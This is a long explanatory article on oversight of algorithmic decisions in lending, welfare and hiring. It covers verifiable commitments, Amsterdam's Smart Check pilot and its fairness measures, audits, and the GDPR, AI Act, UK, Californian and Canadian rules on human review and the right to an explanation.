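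The lender starts with a cryptographic commitment. A program converts the text of the rule and a long random key into a short code, which the lender publishes in January. Nobody can work out the rule from the code. The key prevents a competitor from finding the rule by feeding likely formulas into the program until one produces the same code. The lender has no practical way to find a different rule that fits the code. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the rule, the lender hands over the rule and the key, and the court checks that they produce the code from January.

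A zero-knowledge proof allows the lender to prove something about the rule without revealing the rule itself. In the same way, someone can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls she thinks are identical are different, without telling her which is red and which is green. The friend hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours will always know whether she swapped them. Someone who was bluffing would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

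In the loan example, the lender proves that it knows a rule R and a key k for which

commit(R, k) = c and R(x) = y

Here c is the published code, x is the applicant's record and y is her score. She receives the proof with her refusal in March and can check it with her own software. All she learns about the rule from January is that it gives her record a score of 40. She should also check that other applicants' proofs refer to the same code, since the lender could have committed to a special rule for her under a different code.

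Overseeing the whole process would expose some faults that an explanation could conceal. If a lender's staff quietly overrode its scores, as Earnest's underwriters could before 2018, the lender could not produce valid proofs for those decisions. Oversight could also catch undeserved favours, which individual complaints tend to miss because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, people who check only their own decisions can't be relied on to report departures from the rule that benefit them.

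But a proof that the lender followed its rule is no evidence that the rule is a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an organisation could also prove certain facts about the content of its rule, for example that a credit decision ignores race. The imaginary lender could easily prove that its formula ignores group membership, but it would still wrongly refuse 15% of creditworthy applicants in group B. Neither proof would show that the applicant's record is accurate. The two missed payments on her file are someone else's, but the formula does produce 40 when they are included, so the lender could still prove that it had followed its rule.

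Such proofs also require a lot of computing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an early system that could prove facts about how a developer had trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its creators had not yet extended it to more complex models.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to oversee an algorithm. When people apply for welfare in the city, caseworkers look for irregularities and send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find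 more errors among those it did investigate.

The city chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned to predict which applications city staff would consider "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. Like the hospital's algorithm, Smart Check predicted a stand-in for what its users wanted to know.

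The city then had to decide what it meant by fair. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
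| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants.

This conflict has a mathematical basis. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, t the share of those people the model flags, and d the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of everyone else that it wrongly flags is then

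f = p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × t

Based on the city's figures, p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If t and d were the same for both groups, f would still be about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. A more accurate model can reduce several kinds of bias at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind always increases another. But as long as the model makes mistakes and p differs between the groups, these measures can't all be equal for both groups. The values of p also come from the judgement of investigators, who may be biased.

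Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the model on recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

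To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating and more weight to cases of those whom staff had cleared, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in false alarms almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

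In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not tested for.

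A mismatch between the training data and normal practice probably explains part of the failure. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a cutoff that suited the training data would flag far too many new applicants. The city could have raised the cutoff to flag fewer people, but the mismatch would not explain why the bias had reversed. Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, for example, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would have been only 1.3 standard errors. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could make the evidence stronger or weaker.

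Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, since it found a serious bias without exposing anyone to an unnecessary investigation. But the pilot supports Weerts's point, because the corrected model did well in tests and then failed on new applicants.

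The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted another year to improve the model. Process oversight worked, in that people found the fault and had the power to stop the system. The ability to explain each score was not enough to reveal the biases, which officials found by comparing groups.

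Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, sees this as choosing a process with its own problems. Before stopping a system, an organisation has to compare it with whatever will replace it. That was difficult in Amsterdam, and accounts of the pilot differ. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced them and the city could no longer compare the two.

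### Making institutions justify their systems

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and guidelines that call for human oversight. Green uses "human oversight" to mean reviewing individual cases, and argues that people cannot do this reliably, so the policies give governments a false sense of security and shift the blame for bad systems onto frontline staff. After a facial recognition system contributed to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the city's police chief blamed sloppy detectives. Yet police leaders had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

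Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency has to explain in writing why one is appropriate. Green would rule out some uses completely, including police facial recognition. For the rest, how large a role the algorithm should have depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, but an untrustworthy one should play no part in decisions that require a lot of judgement.

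If staff will review the outputs, the agency also has to show that they can do it well. Green suggests experimenting first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use. Afterwards the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

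The experiments on case review give this proposal considerable support. Green wrote about governments, but the same reasoning would apply to a lender that promises its customers a human check.

Amsterdam met many of these demands. It documented its reasons, assessed the model's effects on human rights and consulted outside experts. It presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others. The city dropped some variables, including age, because the committee objected to them. But in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

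Under Green's proposal, the city would have needed approval from the public or an elected body. A vote would not have made the model more accurate, and councillors who saw the encouraging test results might well have approved it. But they would have had to debate whether the city should screen people in this way at all, a question no bias test could settle. The pilot also shows why approval should not be permanent, since the evidence that justified a trial in the spring was no longer enough to support the system by the autumn.

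### Empty audits, limited access and altered records

Organisations can turn audits into a formality. Since July 2023 New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit report, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing results. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

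Passing an audit may also mean very little. The imaginary lender approves 95% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 85% of those in group B. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.89, which is above the 0.80 benchmark, so the lender would pass even though it wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants in group B three times as often as those in group A. Busuioc adds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, so an auditor's findings achieve little if nobody has to act on them.

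Auditors also depend on what organisations let them see. In Barcelona, the company behind the search platform did not tell the auditors or the agency that used it how the platform matched or ranked candidates. Nobody recorded which candidates the platform had left out of its search results, or why staff had chosen particular keywords. Galdón-Clavell could measure unequal results but often could not tell which step had caused them.

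Even willing organisations face limits on what they can share. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports instead wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data. To protect applicants' privacy, the city gave the journalists only the totals, so they had to trust its numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

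Better records could help, but people may behave differently when they know that someone will check them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive, for example because some colleagues had become more careful. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or avoid keeping records. One described people who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

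The researchers recruited these people online, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the survey cannot establish how common such tampering is, but it does show that a complete set of records can still mislead an auditor.

Cryptography offers some protection against this. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and lets the public verify that secret records follow secret rules. If organisations had to commit to each record when they created it, an auditor could detect later changes. But the missed payment in the applicant's file was wrong when the credit bureau entered it, so a system that prevents tampering would preserve the error.

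## Where the law requires human oversight

Most legal rules on automated decisions began with the idea that someone affected by an individual decision should be able to have a person review it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied a version of this idea since 2018. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties to design, staff and monitor the whole system. The United Kingdom, California and Canada have their own rules. Several of these laws stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, so a lender's obligations can depend on how its loan officers handle each application.

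### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards.

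These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. This is usually the deployer.

Article 22 is therefore a rule about case review, which a lender can provide at either of two points. An officer can take a real part in each refusal before it goes out, in which case the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Or the lender can refuse people automatically under one of the exceptions and provide a reviewer for anyone who asks. The first arrangement can leave an applicant worse off. Suppose an officer considers her file seriously enough to count as real involvement, but fails to notice that a payment in it belongs to a stranger. Article 22 then gives her no right to a second review, although she could have contested an automatic refusal. She would have to rely on her separate rights to see her data and have errors corrected.

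A lender breaches Article 22 if it refuses people automatically without a valid exception, or if it has an exception but offers no human reviewer. It also breaches it if it tries to avoid these duties by adding a person who has no influence on the decision. In joint guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role was much more than symbolic. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

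None of this would reveal that the lender wrongly refuses one group more often than another. The GDPR deals with such patterns mainly in Article 35, which requires an impact assessment before an organisation begins extensive, systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions. The organisation must assess the risks to people's rights and explain how it will address them. But Article 35 does not require it to compare error rates between groups, so a lender could complete the assessment without finding the difference.

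### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that Article 22 can apply to credit bureaus, which had seemed exempt because they produce scores and leave the lending decisions to banks. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score on her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, she sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the European court whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

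The European court held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes calculating a person's creditworthiness. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman the information that Article 22 decisions require, and the bank generally would not have it to give. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

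After this ruling, who made the decision depends on how much the score influences the result, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. The bureau can be in breach even though it never refuses anyone, unless it has a valid exception. SCHUFA now describes its score as one of several kinds of data that banks consult. If banks do weigh the other data, the score may fall outside Article 22. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a bureau may know little about how each of its customers uses its scores.

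The ruling also affects where a human reviewer would work. Article 22 requires intervention "on the part of the controller", which here is the bureau. A reviewer at the bureau cannot grant a loan, but if the problem is another person's missed payment, she is better placed than the loan officer to find it because she can check how it got into the file.

### Has the omnibus changed Article 22?

Article 22 has not changed, but the European Commission has proposed amending it. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November and known as the Digital Omnibus, would revise several laws on data and reword Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewording would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission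 with conditions.

The Council, which represents the member states, has moved away from part of this plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft, dated 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), appears to keep the wording of a right but still changes the exception for contracts. A company could rely on that exception even if a human could have made the decision. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive.

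The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a lender that could rely on loan officers has difficulty claiming that it needs to automate refusals. Under the June draft, the availability of loan officers would no longer weaken that claim. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but more of them would get it only after a refusal, and only if they asked.

Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should have a position in February.

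### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act covers both how organisations build and run a system and what happens in an individual case. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting job applications and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

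The Act might not cover the imaginary lender's formula at all. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and someone could easily have written this formula by hand. A model that a computer fitted to past loans is more likely to qualify as AI. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so Article 22 would cover an automatic refusal by either.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

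- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

A provider would breach Article 14 if it sold a lender software that displayed a score and offered no way to override it. If the lender disabled the software's override button, the lender would be at fault.

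The list covers both case review and process oversight. An officer can override a single refusal, and a manager can interrupt the process by switching the model off. But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to review every output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

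Providers also have duties that involve little direct contact with individual cases. They must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, test for accuracy, and make sure the system logs events automatically. Once the system is on the market, they must collect information on its performance. These tasks could uncover unequal rates of wrongful refusal. A provider that skipped them would be in breach even if someone carefully reviewed every refusal.

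### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and, where it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system while the risk is addressed. A lender that learned that its system refused some groups more often than others could be in breach if it kept using it.

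Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules in financial services law. Six months may be too short for an employer that wants to know whether its hiring software was right, because the employer may have deleted a recruit's score by the time she has been in the job for a year.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, and most organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to examine how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Their assessment must cover who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. This resembles Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. Unlike Article 27, Green would also require agencies to show by experiment that their reviewers can oversee the algorithm, and to submit the result to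 the public or an elected body.

These rules can be met even if the overseer exercises no judgement. A provider might supply a clear screen and a working override, and warn users about automation bias. The lender might then appoint a trained officer with full authority, who confirms every refusal without reading the files. The lender may breach its duty to monitor if it ignores her conduct. But Article 14 is about what the system enables an overseer to do, and its requirement on automation bias concerns awareness, so an officer can know that people rely too much on scores and still do so herself.

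The maximum fine for breaching the duties in Articles 14 and 26 is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 of the Act also gives some people a right to an explanation.

### Later dates and late standards

Nobody can yet breach Articles 14 and 26, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them:

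| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including credit, hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by a separate deadline. Someone who is refused a loan today has to rely on the GDPR.

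When the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties in July 2026, they said that late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under Article 14, a provider must work out how much oversight is "appropriate and proportionate", and a standard could turn this into specific design requirements and tests. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has officially recognised is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, but the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. Their draft on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency.

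The amending regulation also weakens the general rule on training, which affects the quality of oversight. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations now only have to take measures to support its development, because legislators considered the original duty too burdensome, especially for small companies. Article 26 will still require deployers of high-risk systems to choose trained overseers.

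The other change makes process oversight easier. A lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether it wrongly refuses one ethnic group more often than another. The GDPR treats ethnicity as especially sensitive data, but the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The new regulation extends this permission to deployers, such as lenders, because a system can also become biased through the way an organisation uses it. The regulation does not require deployers to check for bias.

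### Tests of real involvement in three countries

The UK, California and Canada differ most over what happens when software advises a person who then makes the decision.

| | United Kingdom | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act | Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Who must comply | Public and private organisations | Businesses that the privacy act covers | Most federal departments and agencies |
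| When the rules apply | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | Technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | A system assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision |
| Dates | In force since 5 February 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026, with duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | In force since April 2019, last revised in June 2025 |

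A new UK Act has replaced the country's version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement, and the Act barely explains what "meaningful" involves. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations with more detail. Under the regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act but is more specific, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it, have the authority and competence to reject it, and consider other relevant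 factors. A British lender would breach the new rule if a clerk automatically approved an algorithm's refusals and the lender treated this as meaningful involvement, so gave applicants no way to contest the result.

California's regulations contain the most precise test of human involvement. A human is involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If she doesn't meet all three conditions, the business must tell people about the technology before using it and usually let them opt out. The business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

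The middle part of the test is the hardest to pass. An officer who handles 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a score but hardly enough to analyse it alongside the rest of the file. However, the regulations set no minimum time, and it is unclear whether "relevant" information would include the credit bureau's original records. The question will not arise for many lenders because the privacy act exempts data already covered by a federal law on financial privacy.

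California adds some process oversight by requiring businesses to assess the risks of using this technology for significant decisions. For certain hiring and admissions decisions, a business need not offer an opt-out if its system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on that exception safely, an employer would need evidence about how the system treats many applicants.

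Canada's directive covers software that only assists a decision-maker, so adding a person to the process does not exempt a department. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The system may make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. At every level, the department must test the system for unintended bias before launch, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. Systems above the lowest level also need review by outside experts.

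A department would breach the directive if a high-impact system issued final refusals of a benefit by itself, or if people signed every refusal but nobody had tested the system. The directive specifies much less than California's regulations about what the person making the final decision must do, and it is an internal government policy with no fines. But it avoids a weakness in the British and Californian rules, which let an organisation escape many of its duties by making its reviewers only just good enough to meet the legal standard.

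### What the rules assume about reviewers

In 2025 the EDPS examined several assumptions about human reviewers. Its paper does not interpret the law, but much of the law rests on these assumptions. One is that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART, which classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is acting alone and oversee it accordingly. The SCHUFA judgment supports this approach because it is based on the score's influence. Canada's directive makes the presumption unnecessary.

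All these rules depend to some extent on the reviewer's authority. The EDPS warns that reviewers with formal authority may be afraid to use it, because they could face consequences for overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right. They may also feel unqualified to disagree with a system that handles complex data. A regulator that looks only at job descriptions would miss both problems, and could learn more by asking what happened to the last few employees who overrode the system.

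AI systems can also mislead competent overseers. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This finding counts against rules that treat expertise as a safeguard, but less against Article 14's emphasis on awareness, because the study did not establish whether warning the radiologists would have helped.

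A lender might try to save its reviewers' time by sending them only the difficult cases. The EDPS cautions that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle. Suppose the lender refers every score from 45 to 55 to an officer and decides the rest automatically. The applicant with a stranger's missed payment scores 40, so the system refuses her, and no officer sees her file unless she asks for a human review. The range accounts for uncertainty about where the cutoff should be, not for errors in an applicant's record.

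The legal tests also leave out some of what makes an overseer effective. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. California's test covers causal power by requiring authority, and epistemic access by requiring the ability to interpret and analyse. It does not directly cover the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 26 of the AI Act comes closer to covering them because it requires "support", which could reasonably include enough time and sensible targets.

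Legal requirements for human oversight tend to rest on the assumption that a person and a machine will do better together than either alone. The EDPS gives the Boeing 737 MAX as a counterexample. Its software automatically adjusted the stabiliser, and Boeing expected pilots to handle anything unusual. But the pilots had too little training and information about the software to override it reliably in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Lending is a very different task, but experiments on case review also give reason to doubt the assumption.

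The EDPS therefore defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This is stricter than requiring authority, training or time spent on a file, because a reviewer could have all three and still make decisions worse. None of the five sets of rules explicitly requires an organisation to report how often its reviewers override correct and incorrect outputs, which would show whether their oversight meets this standard.

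## Where the law requires an explanation

Even a careful review can leave the applicant not knowing why the lender refused her. Several laws give her a separate right to know the reason. European lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR was one of them, because it mentions an explanation of an automated decision only in its non-binding preamble.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Three articles of the GDPR require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require it when an organisation obtains someone's data or soon afterwards, and Article 15 requires it when the person asks. Recital 71, the part of the preamble that discusses Article 22 and its safeguards, adds a right to an explanation of the decision.

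In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the law contains no such right. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a lender can do before anyone applies, and explaining a particular decision. When a lender collects an applicant's data, there is no decision to explain yet, so Articles 13 and 14 can only concern the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing, so they read it the same way. The drafting history also supported their reading, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentioned it only in the recital. They considered the lack of this right a weakness in the law.

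Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it should help her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are separate, since someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out the result. This is true of the imaginary lender's formula but less so of an opaque model, because a general list of the model's factors would not tell the applicant which of them led to her rejection.

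### The phone contract that settled it

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had assessed her, the bureau told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

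An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough, but CK had trouble getting the ruling enforced. A second court asked an expert what the bureau should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The bureau would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

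In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. Its main reason, which is close to Selbst and Powles's argument, was that people can't fully use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must therefore be faithful, and a plausible account of some other method would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet had given the phone company a different result from the one it showed CK, it would have to explain the difference.

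A company's explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of her data the company used. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain even a complex system. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed.

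The court treated checking the data as a separate matter. Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so that they can check that it is correct. The loan applicant could use the copy to find the entry that belongs to someone else.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. The court held that a company can't decide this itself. The company must give the information it says is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

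The judgment concerns solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling include a credit score that a bank draws on strongly. If a loan officer plays a real part in the decision and the score matters less, the applicant's right to an explanation is uncertain. Article 15 requires the information "at least" for solely automated decisions, and the court did not say whether the duty covers other decisions.

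### Article 86 of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

The AI Act contains an explicit right to an explanation, which also covers decisions in which a person took part. The wording quoted here is from *Article 86* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, which includes the July 2026 amendments and marks no changes to this article.

The right belongs to "any affected person subject to a decision", so the refused applicant can use it, but a campaign group can't use it on its own behalf. The decision must be "taken by the deployer", here the lender, which must also provide the explanation. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a credit bureau may itself have to explain its score.

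The right applies only if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. The article does not require the decision to be based "solely" on the output, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an officer sign each refusal, or even consider each one seriously. It is less clear how much the output has to matter. The Act's preamble describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. If courts adopt that stricter test, the right might not cover refusals where the officer treated the score as one consideration among several.

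Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", except those in point 2, which covers safety components of infrastructure such as roads and water supplies. The list includes credit scoring but leaves out many medical devices, so a patient whose doctor relies on diagnostic software may have no claim under the article.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The test for the effect is objective, and a loan refusal can meet it, but whether the effect is harmful depends on the person's own view. An applicant who believes the lender discriminated against her should not have to prove it first, since she may need the explanation to find out whether it did.

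She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The lender might say that software calculated her score, that its policy is to refuse anyone below 50, and that an officer confirmed the refusal without seeing other evidence. She would learn how much human judgement went into the decision, but not why she scored 40.

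The other is "the main elements of the decision taken". On a narrow reading, these are the considerations the lender acted on, so it could answer that her score was too low. On a broader reading, it would also have to name the factors that produced the score. The text gives the narrow reading some support because it refers to the main elements of the decision, not of the output. But a score alone gives her little to challenge, and the preamble says the explanation should provide a basis for exercising her rights. The broader reading therefore makes better sense when the score decided the outcome. If the officer refused her mainly for another reason, such as a doubtful payslip, that reason would be a main element whatever the software calculated.

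Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR if software refused them automatically. Article 86 matters most when a person was involved in the refusal.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

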